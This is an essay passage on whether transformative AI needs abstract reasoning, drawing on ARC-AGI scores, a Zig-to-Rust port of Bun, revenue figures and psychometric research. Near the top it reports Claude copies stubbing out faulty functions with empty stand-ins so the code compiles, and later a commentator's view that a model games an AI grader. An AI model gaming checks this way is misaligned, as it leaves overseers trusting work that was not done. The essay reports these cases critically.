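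Sumner contributed more than the phrase "one supervising engineer" suggests. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, tried the process on three files first, and read the workflows' output for most of the 11 days. When he asked for code that compiled, copies of Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which also compile. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem went away within a few hours. He had found a general rule that covered the few bad cases he had seen, which is rather like solving an abstraction puzzle.

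The tests missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One was the stray byte in the example above. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the expression inside an "assert" statement, but release builds leave out the Rust statement that Claude chose, so in one place they skipped a necessary step. In another file, Claude left a placeholder number that cut the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the lower limit.

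Still, the port works. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes. The evidence for the port's quality is much stronger than the evidence for the estimate of labour saved, because nobody did the port by hand for comparison.

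Bun shows that a year's worth of skilled work, if Sumner is roughly right, can consist mostly of steps that existing material specifies and a machine can check. It can't show that a model that can't reason abstractly could do such work, because the leading models of 2026 pass most of the grid puzzles. It is also weaker evidence about new products, which start without old code to copy or a million checks to pass.

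### Where the route breaks

The empty functions passed because the compiler checks whether code is valid, not whether it does its job. Lenient verifiers are least reliable on hard problems, where few attempts are correct. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right in 10% of its attempts, about 92% of the solutions that pass are correct. If it is right in 0.1% of attempts, only about 9% of passing solutions are correct. More attempts don't raise these percentages, because false passes grow in proportion to real ones.

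An essay or a business plan may have no test suite. Developers can use another AI model as the grader, but then the system may learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and seems very good at getting high ratings from an AI grader. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish how the model came to behave this way, but it is consistent with what one would expect from training against a weak verifier.

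Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had predicted something similar for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day the model was released, Marcus (2026) called it impressive but suspected it would perform best in verifiable domains and have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He labelled his take "VERY tentative", and he hadn't had early access to the model.

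If Marcus is right, a model with near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 still struggles where nothing can check its work. Abstraction could be necessary even so, since an ability can be necessary without being enough. But better abstraction, at least of the kind these games measure, wouldn't make up for having no way to check the work. A defender of the necessity claim could answer that the games measure only part of the ability. ARC Prize, quoted by Live Science, has made the related point that closed and deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

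Slow feedback can be nearly as bad as none. A thousand rounds of revision take about a week if each test takes ten minutes, but 500 years if each test is a six-month trial of a new sales policy. A company can run some trials side by side, but it can't try a thousand policies on the same customers.

Thin coverage causes a different kind of failure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two earlier models went wrong in the games. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 spent the opening clicking around based on a wrong theory about a progress timer. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the relevant mirror effect but kept turning to ideas from familiar games such as Tetris and Pong. Both models had plenty of stored ideas, which misled them. The games also give very little feedback before a level ends, so thin coverage may not be the only cause.

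ARC Prize describes collecting domain knowledge and building verifiers as costly, specialized work, and thinks that many potentially automatable problems, perhaps most, cost too much to automate for now. The Bun port avoided this cost because the team already had its tests. For most office work, someone would have to build the verifier first. If a verifier for one type of insurance claim cost $200,000 and automation saved $50 per claim, it would pay for itself after 4,000 claims. That would take 40 years for a type of claim that comes up 100 times a year.

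This partly restores the argument from novelty. The rarer a situation is, the less worthwhile it is to prepare a model for it, even if preparation is technically easy. Someone who can work out what to do on the spot would still be useful in those cases.

### The Duke University test

Developers can also supply a missing procedure through a harness, but a test with Duke University shows that this can work unevenly. Each frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, so a model that keeps every frame in its context window soon fills it. The Duke team's harness let the model write and run Python code to search its record of earlier moves for what it needed. The team developed the harness on three public games, and the model solved all three with about as many actions as people take.

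ARC Prize then took harnesses built on those three games and tried them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of these games, TR87. It made no difference on another, BP35.

Both games appear to have been new to the harness, which transferred to one and failed completely on the other. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper names the three games that the researchers worked on, and TR87 isn't one of them. These details don't quite fit The Decoder's report of 97.1% on a "known" environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one, or the similar lesson ARC Prize draws, that performance on seen environments doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The uneven results are a problem for anyone who needs a dependable system, but they aren't evidence that the harness worked only where its builders had prepared it.

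Two games are too few to measure a rate of transfer. Symbolica (2026), an AI company, reported that the same model scored 36% on the 25 public games with Symbolica's own harness and finished seven of them. That score is unverified, and ARC Prize never reports results on the public games as official, because designers may have used those games to develop their systems. NVIDIA later claimed that an agent system it describes as general-purpose raised the ARC-AGI-3 score of a newer model, Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100%. NVIDIA has an interest in the result. If it holds up on games that the system's designers hadn't seen, the Duke result was uneven partly because of the limits of AI in early 2026.

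These harnesses may work by turning a strange problem into a familiar one. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in a mid-year contest to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, and described it as treating each game like an interactive coding problem. Models are trained on an enormous amount of Python but very little that resembles the games. Code can also check a guess about the rules against every recorded move, so the harness supplies part of a verifier. A person had to think of this conversion, but it can be reused.

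### Whether the loop is itself abstraction

Someone who holds the ability reading could accept all of this and reply that proposing, testing and revising are abstraction seen from the outside. A programmer who sees three failed tests and works out the common cause has inferred an unstated rule from a few examples. ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that, from the perspective of information theory, "refinement is intelligence". When it tested GPT-6 Astra, it observed the model turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and using its own shorthand to keep track of them, which almost certainly involves abstraction. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

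But a loop of proposing and testing answers doesn't need much abstraction when tests are fast and cheap, because trial and error can replace much of it. The brute-force entries of 2020 ran the same kind of loop on grid puzzles, using blind search instead of good proposals. A system can make thousands of poor guesses if each test costs a fraction of a cent, but its first few guesses have to be good if each test takes a year.

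No amount of testing can replace some kinds of abstraction. Two rules fit all the examples in the small puzzle at the start, and a loop that checks candidates against the examples would accept either one. The faults in Bun were similar, because two versions of the code passed every test but only one was right.

An experiment could help separate the explanations. Researchers could invent a programming language with unfamiliar rules, write a compiler and thorough tests for it, and count how many attempts a model needs to port a program into it. The verifier would be as good as Bun's, but the model would have no prior knowledge of the language. A model that learned the language from a few error messages would be showing the ability that the puzzles are meant to test, while one that needed a hundred thousand attempts would be relying on the verifier.

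A system could do a great deal of paid work that draws on broad knowledge and has checkable results without ever seeing a coloured-grid puzzle. This counts against the claim that transformative AI must score well on such puzzles. Whether that work could add up to a transformation depends on how much of the economy's work meets these two conditions, or could meet them at an acceptable cost.

A weaker form of the ability reading survives, because current models have at least some of the ability and nobody can point to a version of the Bun port done without it. But if a little abstraction is enough for much of the work when results are easy to test, then even if AI needs abstraction, it may not need more than it already has. A defender would have to say how much is required and for which work.

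The route reading benefits most, since the two conditions help identify work that might require abstract puzzle-solving: jobs whose results are hard to check, and fields with little existing knowledge to train on. Parts of research are easier to check, because software can verify a formal proof. But a job whose results are hard to check doesn't necessarily require more abstraction. A manager who is very good at puzzles still has to wait three years to find out whether a new factory was a good idea. Defenders of the route reading need evidence that people or models with more of the ability do better at such work, and that more experience or better records wouldn't have helped as much.

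## Models that failed the puzzles while doing useful work

In June 2025, the best commercial AI model solved fewer than one in ten ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* lists 8.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 6.5% for OpenAI's o3, and refers to "common and complete failure". Even so, Anthropic said its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion by August.

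Models that did badly on the puzzles were already doing work that people paid for. How much this counts against the claim that transformative AI requires abstract puzzle-solving depends on how badly the models really did and what kind of work they did.

### Puzzle scores beside results at work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. A horizon of 121 minutes refers to tasks that take a person 121 minutes, however long the model takes. METR (2026) published the horizons of many models in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January. In March it corrected a modelling error, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%.

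GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers a wider range of jobs. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying in just under half of the comparisons, while OpenAI's GPT-5 won or tied in about 40%.

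| Model and date of puzzle score | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, June 2025 | 3.0% at medium effort, 6.5% at high | – | Horizon of 121 minutes* |
| Claude Opus 4, June 2025 | 8.6% | – | Just under half of GDPval comparisons (its successor, Opus 4.1) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 9.9% | – | Horizon of 214 minutes*; about 40% of GDPval comparisons |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | – | Horizon of 320 minutes* |
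| Claude Opus 4.6, February and March 2026 | 68.8% | 0.50% | Horizon of about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | Proof of an open mathematical conjecture, according to OpenAI |

\* Measured before METR's correction. The corrected value for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 256 minutes.

The pairs are approximate, since the organizations may have run the same model with different settings, and o3's puzzle score more than doubled between medium and high effort. But no plausible adjustment would make o3 or GPT-5 good at ARC-AGI-2. Both could complete about half of programming tasks that take a skilled person a couple of hours, but they failed at least nine in ten puzzles that take most people a few minutes.

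The work in the table suits models that have broad knowledge and little else. Software can score most of METR's tasks, and GDPval gives the model a full description of each task and the files it needs. Real employees often have to find out what the task is, which GDPval mostly doesn't test. The scores show that o3 and GPT-5 could do a good deal of well-specified work, but they are weaker evidence of how well the models could do the rest of a job.

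The last two rows are weaker evidence of a missing ability than the first three, since poor memory alone can cause a low score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI was "puzzled" by Sol's low score, given that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. (The conjecture says that if removing any single link from a network leaves everything connected, the network has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice.) In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first of six levels. Sol finished all six once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history, so poor memory caused at least part of its failure.

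### How much of the ability the failing models had

At high effort, o3 solved 60.8% of the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and Claude Opus 4 solved 35.7%. Someone who holds the ability reading can fairly say that these models had some of the ability and that it was enough for the work they did. Better evidence comes from models that answer without a long chain of reasoning first, which scored at or near zero. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize measured Grok 3 at 5.5%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 4.4% and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-Nano at 0.0%. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 3 and Maverick both scored 0.0%.

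People used models of this kind widely. The same ARC Prize article says that models without extended reasoning were driving exponential growth in the use of AI tools from Zapier, a company that sells software for automating office tasks. It also notes that not all users preferred o3 to 4o, an OpenAI model that answers directly. In December 2025, ARC Prize cited an OpenAI figure that only about 10% of ChatGPT's free users had ever tried its "thinking" mode. Most free users had presumably got what they wanted from models that could barely do the easy puzzles.

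This is good evidence that drafting, summarizing and routine automation don't need much abstraction. It doesn't support the same conclusion about work in general, because a free user who wants a letter rewritten is asking for very little.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a different account of 2025. It says that models became good at reasoning, that progress on ARC-AGI-2 confirmed this, and that the new capabilities gave coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex "considerable product-market fit". If that is right, AI became much more useful for skilled work just as it acquired the ability that the puzzles test, which would support the claim that this ability is necessary for transformative AI.

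Among the four models with a horizon listed in the table, those with higher ARC-AGI-2 scores also had longer horizons. Claude Opus 4 is an exception, because it scored better than o3 on the puzzles but METR measured a shorter horizon for it. GDPval results also rose with puzzle scores. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 70% of GDPval comparisons, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 for the Pro version of that model. So models could do useful work while scoring low on the puzzles, but the two abilities generally improved together. Newer models are better at nearly everything, though, so the two would improve together whether or not one depends on the other. Comparing models of about the same age avoids this problem.

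### Five models released within six weeks

Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports results for models from autumn 2026 on two measures of work, CWE-bench and the Vals Index. CWE-bench tests whether a model can fix security vulnerabilities in software. The Vals Index combines tasks from fields such as finance, law and coding, weighted by each sector's share of the US economy. ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for the same models, all dated between 1 September and 13 October.

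| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | CWE-bench | Vals Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 68% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | 67% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 68% | 68.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 58% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 68% | 55.0% |

Grok 4.7 solves about a third fewer puzzles than Astra but fixes vulnerabilities just as well. It beats Fable 5.1 by ten points at fixing vulnerabilities, despite being nearly 30 points behind on the puzzles. On the Vals Index, the top three models rank in the reverse of their puzzle order, although Grok is last on both.

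Five models is a very small sample, and the work scores come from coverage of Google's own launch. The three-way tie at 68% may also mean that the remaining CWE-bench tasks are faulty or extremely hard, which would hide real differences between the models. Still, if puzzle-solving limited this kind of work, Grok would probably do worse at it. The Vals result supports the necessity claim more, since Grok, the weakest puzzle solver, is eight points behind the next model on a broad range of work, though there might be many other reasons for that gap.

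Grok 4.7 also scored only 10% on ARC-AGI-3, so some useful models still fail the puzzles. Most of them are now small or cheap. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, lower than o3's score sixteen months earlier.

### Revenue before and after the scores rose

If customers had been waiting for the ability ARC-AGI-2 tests, Anthropic's revenue should have grown faster once its models acquired it. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is 13 times the figure for August 2025. Over the same year, the ARC-AGI-2 score of Anthropic's best models rose from about 9% to 90.4%, the score ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives for the model released in July.

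Anthropic's revenue grew about as fast while its models failed ARC-AGI-2 as it did while they were learning to pass it. The earlier fivefold increase, over seven or eight months, is equivalent to 11-fold to 16-fold growth over a year.

The figures show that customers would pay a lot for a model that failed these puzzles, but not that the ability to solve them was worthless. Keeping up the same percentage growth from a base five times as large is much harder, and better reasoning may have made it possible. Revenue also partly reflects what customers expect, since a company can pay for AI tools for a year before finding out whether they help.

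### Systems that solve puzzles and do nothing else

Some very small programs can solve some of the puzzles but can't do the useful work that large language models do. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, can't write a sentence. It has 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while the largest language models have around a trillion. According to ARC Prize, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4 scored 35.7% and 8.6%, though not necessarily on the same puzzles.

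The network starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times based on the puzzle and the current guess, then uses the scratchpad to improve the guess. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, which gives it many chances to correct its mistakes without having to be large.

CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. It has no training before it sees a puzzle. It starts with random parameters and trains on that one puzzle for about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card, searching for the shortest description of the puzzle. When two rules fit the examples, as in the small puzzle at the start, a method like this should favour the rule that takes less information to state.

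CompressARC should count as fairly intelligent by Chollet's definition, because it turns about three examples into a working rule with no experience of other puzzles, although whatever its designers built into the network counts as priors. Employers have no use for it, however, and fluid intelligence seems to have very little economic value without knowledge to apply it to. Knowledge was worth billions of dollars in 2025, even in models without much fluid intelligence.

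The winner of the 2025 competition is a less impressive example of abstraction. Chollet and colleagues report that a team from NVIDIA scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly three times the best commercial score from June, at $0.20 per task. The team's language model had 4 billion parameters. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* says the winning teams needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples, so NVIDIA's result is closer to what Chollet calls buying skill.

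Large models can also do well on puzzles and badly at a job. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* describes a test from November 2026 in which models had to identify the exact variant of a car from its identification number, with access to the open web. The best general model identified 4 cars in 20. The models tested included Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3. Interpreter 3, a specialized model trained on licensed manufacturer data, identified 19 in 20. Partly sells Interpreter 3 and ran the test itself, which is some reason to doubt the size of the gap. It is still plausible that the licensed data helped, because reasoning alone can't reveal which brake pads a manufacturer fitted in a given year.

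None of these cases refutes the claim that abstraction is necessary, which is different from claiming that it is enough. But they show that a puzzle score is a poor guide to how useful a system is.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months

ARC-AGI-1 lasted a long time. Scores stayed at around 20% or below until 2024, five years after its release. Its successors fell much faster:

| Date | Best score by a commercial model | Benchmark |
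|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 8.6% | ARC-AGI-2 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 45.1% | ARC-AGI-2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% | ARC-AGI-2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.5% | ARC-AGI-2 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.50% | ARC-AGI-3 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | ARC-AGI-3 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% | ARC-AGI-3 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |

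The November figure comes from a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), which inferred from the jump that Google had made a major breakthrough.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, the latter below the older Opus 4.6's score. Differences that small probably mean nothing. Sol then became the first leading model with a verified win in any of the games, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Eight weeks later, Astra was winning most of them.

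Astra's better-known score of 99.9% came with the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize's harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes between moves. Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW made this comparison too and later pointed out the mistake. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

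Extra reasoning raised Astra's score much more with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize measured 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.4% at medium effort, and TNW reports 96.7% with reasoning switched off. Perhaps Astra needed the extra effort mainly to redo reasoning it had lost. The Standard runs also cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than at medium ($48,090), because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

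The Standard score is better for comparing models, but the higher score is better evidence of how Astra would perform at work, because an employer would use whatever memory features the provider offers. Chollet seems to accept such features. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. ARC Prize's leaderboard now shows 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100% for GPT-6.2 without naming the harness, so these scores shouldn't be put in the same series as the earlier ones.

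Some of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but couldn't tell how much this had helped. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Heavy practice on grids could explain the gap, but so could poor memory or exploration.

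Neither explanation of the high scores does much to support the claim that transformative AI requires abstract puzzle-solving. If the scores come mostly from practice, the most useful models in the world still lack the ability, and they join the list of models that are useful without it. If the scores are genuine, models gained the ability within months of each test that was supposed to show they lacked it.

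### Why no failing model transformed anything

No model became transformative while it was failing the puzzles. Anthropic's $65 billion is about 0.06% of world output, which is somewhat over $110 trillion a year. The value to customers may be several times what they pay, but even ten times what they pay would be well short of an industrial revolution.

The ability reading predicts this, but so does almost any other view. Leading models failed ARC-AGI-2 for less than a year and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. In December 2025, ARC Prize expected existing AI to take another five to ten years to spread, even just through businesses. So a model that could have transformed the economy over a decade would have had a successor long before anyone noticed that it could. The models that pass all three benchmarks haven't transformed the economy either, though the first of them is only a few months old.

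The gaps closed so quickly that the experiment ended early, but a better one may be under way among the cheap models. Businesses can now choose between a model that scores almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 and one like Haiku 5.5 that fails it. If they keep giving most of their work to the failing model because it costs less, and the results are as good, that work doesn't require the ability to solve such puzzles. If they keep paying extra for the better solver, we would still have to check whether they are paying for its abstract reasoning or for its knowledge, memory or reliability.

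## People who find the puzzles hard and do their jobs well

Many people who miss a good share of abstraction puzzles do their jobs well. If work depended heavily on abstract puzzle-solving, people who are good at such puzzles should be much better workers than people who aren't. Psychologists have about a century of data on a closely related question, though it comes from other reasoning tests, not the ARC puzzles.

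### What ordinary people score

In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues gave the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 to 1,729 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants got five random tasks from either the 400 training tasks or the 400 evaluation tasks, which turned out to be harder. They had three tries at each task and learned only whether each try was right. About ten to twelve people attempted each task.

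| Benchmark | People tested | Average score | Tasks that someone solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, training tasks | 783 | 76.2% in three tries, 72.6% in two | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation tasks | 946 | 64.2% in three tries, 60.2% in two | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Over 400 | 60% | 100%, each by at least two people |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 | – | 100%, each by at least two people |

About a quarter of the people who got evaluation tasks left before finishing. The average would have been 55.9% if they had failed everything they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved it all.

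The puzzles also took longer than the 30 seconds ARC Prize gives for an ARC-AGI-1 task. The average try took more than four minutes on the training tasks and nearly seven on the evaluation tasks. Much of that time went into filling in the grid, but even on tasks they solved, people spent more than a minute per try just thinking.

People's results varied widely around the average. A third of them solved every evaluation task they tried, and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the average 64.2% chance on each of five tasks, only 11% would have solved all five and 0.6% would have solved none. Some of the spread comes from people who left after a task or two, but most of it probably reflects real differences in ability or effort.

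OpenAI's o3 scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, about the same as the average worker given two tries, though the tasks weren't identical because ARC Prize tests models on hidden ones. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 6.5%, while the human average was 60%.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The average person in the ARC-AGI-2 panel failed four in ten tasks. ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of its tasks, which is true only of people as a group.

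The 100% figure for ARC-AGI-3 largely reflects how the games were chosen. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Designers reworked the games that fell short. ARC Prize tested 414 candidates, and the benchmark contains 135. A game can qualify even if most people can't finish it. If each player had a 30% chance of finishing, at least two out of ten would finish about 85% of the time.

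Suppose two of the ten players finish a five-level game and the other eight get stuck after the third level, all playing at the baseline pace. The two finishers score 100% and the others 40%, so the average is 52%, and ARC Prize would still rightly call the game solvable by humans.

The human baseline for each level leaves out people who didn't complete it. If only two of the ten people complete the last level, the baseline is the slower of those two, and a system that matches it has done as well as someone in the top fifth. The median person GPT-6 Astra beats on most levels is therefore the median among those who finished, which on the hard levels is more impressive than beating the median of everyone who tried.

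The sample probably makes people look better too. Players came to a testing centre in San Francisco and got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed from game to game, and it counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions, which left out anyone who gave up at once. These choices are sensible for finding out whether a game is solvable, but less suitable for finding out how a typical person would do. The ARC-AGI-3 paper doesn't give an average score.

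LeGris and colleagues similarly distinguish competence from performance. One success shows that humans can do a task, while the average depends on who takes part, how hard they try and what they are paid. The average is more relevant for comparing an AI system with a worker, since an employer usually gets one person rather than the best two out of ten.

In their June 2024 interview, Chollet told Patel that all the puzzles were very easy for people, that any smart person should get 90 to 95%, and that even a five-year-old would get more than half. When Patel suggested that the average person would probably be mediocre at them, Chollet answered that average people had tried the puzzles and scored about 85%. Patel replied that those people were Mechanical Turk workers, who probably aren't typical of humanity.

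Chollet was probably thinking of an earlier study, which some of the H-ARC researchers worked on. It found an average of 83.8%, but used only 40 tasks, all from the easier training set. On the full set of evaluation tasks, the same kind of worker averaged about 20 points less, so Patel was more accurate about the average. His other objection is harder to settle, because people who work online are used to computer interfaces, which should help them, but the H-ARC participants earned a flat $10 and at most a $1 bonus, which gave them little reason to persist with a hard puzzle.

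### How well reasoning tests predict job performance

For decades, psychologists who study hiring quoted a correlation of .51 between tests of general mental ability and job performance. (A correlation of 0 means that test scores and performance have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect one.) The figure came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which more than 6,500 publications cite.

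Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that the relationship is considerably weaker, at .31. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, reported an even lower estimate, .23, from 113 studies carried out this century. One suggested reason is that the older studies mostly covered manufacturing jobs, whereas employers now also judge people on teamwork.

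Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for. A correlation of .31 accounts for about 10% ($0.31^2 = 0.096$), the old figure of .51 for 26%, and .23 for 5%. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at .31, about 60% of the people in the top half on the test are also in the top half at work, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

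The disagreement about these figures is mostly about range restriction. If a company hires only people with high scores, its employees all have similar scores, and the data will understate how much ability matters. Researchers correct for this with a formula:

$$r_c = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among employees, and $u$ is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among employees. The result depends heavily on $u$. The recent studies found a raw correlation of .16, which rises to about .21 after correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, found that employees' scores had on average 89% of the full spread, which gives a corrected correlation of .23. Earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) used 65%, which would give .31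 from the same data.

Sackett and colleagues argue that the earlier corrections were too large. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and hardly any employer had used the test in question to hire them, so the range of scores had probably not narrowed much. The earlier meta-analyses nevertheless applied corrections taken from studies of applicants, where the narrowing can be severe. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* rejects this argument and the lower estimates. But even if the old figure stands, general mental ability leaves about three quarters of the variation in job performance unexplained.

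### Knowledge predicts work better than abstract reasoning

Tests of general mental ability usually include vocabulary and arithmetic, so they measure a good deal of crystallized intelligence. Nye and colleagues also estimated the correlations for narrower abilities. Their definition of fluid reasoning is very close to what Chollet wants his puzzles to measure.

| Ability | Correlation with performance as rated by others | Correlation with objective measures such as sales |
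|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | .14 | .28 |
| General mental ability | .23 | .37 |
| Reading and writing | .28 | .42 |
| Quantitative knowledge | .33 | .47 |

Fluid reasoning accounts for about 2% of the variation in job performance when performance is rated, and 8% when it is measured objectively. For quantitative knowledge, the figures are 11% and 22%. The estimates for fluid reasoning are uncertain because its difference from the study's baseline group of abilities wasn't statistically significant. The rated and objective figures also aren't independent evidence, because the statistical model adds the same .14 to the correlation for objective measures, whatever the ability.

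A 2011 meta-analysis of more than 400 studies from the past century also found that tests of crystallized ability predicted grades, training results and job performance better than tests of fluid ability did. Fluid ability declines with age while knowledge holds up fairly well, so an employer who hired on fluid ability alone might underestimate older workers. Sackett and colleagues report a correlation of .40 between tests of job-specific knowledge and job performance, though employers can only use these tests for applicants who have already learned the job.

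Fluid ability could still matter more than these figures suggest, because people need it to acquire knowledge. Someone who learns quickly should know more about accounting after ten years than a slower colleague, so a knowledge test will partly reflect their difference in fluid ability. Cognitive tests have also long been very good predictors of how well people learn in higher education and job training. Sackett and colleagues still considered them the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, although nobody had yet rechecked those older estimates for the range-restriction error.

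This reply works better for people than for language models. People have to learn most of what they know for themselves, whereas a model can train on an enormous amount of text that records what others have learned. It can therefore have an accountant's knowledge without the fluid intelligence the accountant needed to acquire it. Even if training is inefficient, the developer only has to train the model once and can then run as many copies as it likes.

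### Experts at the racetrack

The best-known evidence that people can reason in complicated ways without high test scores comes from harness racing. In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker studied 30 men who went to the track regularly. They classed 14 of them as experts, based on how well the men could predict the betting odds at the start of a race from the horses' past records. The experts' average IQ was about 100, much the same as the other 16 men's.

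The researchers then asked the men to compare pairs of horses and worked out statistically which facts each man used and how he combined them. The experts interpreted facts in light of one another. For example, a slow time counts for less against a horse if other horses had forced it to run wide. IQ was almost unrelated to the complexity of a man's reasoning, and experts with low IQs reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with high IQs.

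This striking result comes from only 14 experts, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −.5 and .5, a range that includes almost every estimate psychologists have proposed for ordinary jobs. An IQ test also measures knowledge, not just fluid reasoning. *Domain General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes the role of cognitive ability in acquiring expertise as a matter of continuing controversy, and points out that ability tests consistently correlate with job performance. Still, the handicappers show that long experience can make up for an average test score in at least one demanding activity. They had years of races to learn from, and each result showed whether they had been right, so they met both of ARC Prize's conditions for automation.

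### Large gains on abstract tests

If abstract reasoning limited what people can achieve, a population that became much better at it should achieve much more. Something like that improvement in reasoning seems to have happened in the twentieth century. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), the political scientist James Flynn collected test results from several generations. Some came from matrix tests, a standard measure of fluid intelligence in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and choose the missing piece. On one of these tests, the average score of young Dutch men called up for military service rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982, so an average man in 1982 would have beaten about nine in ten of those tested 30 years earlier.

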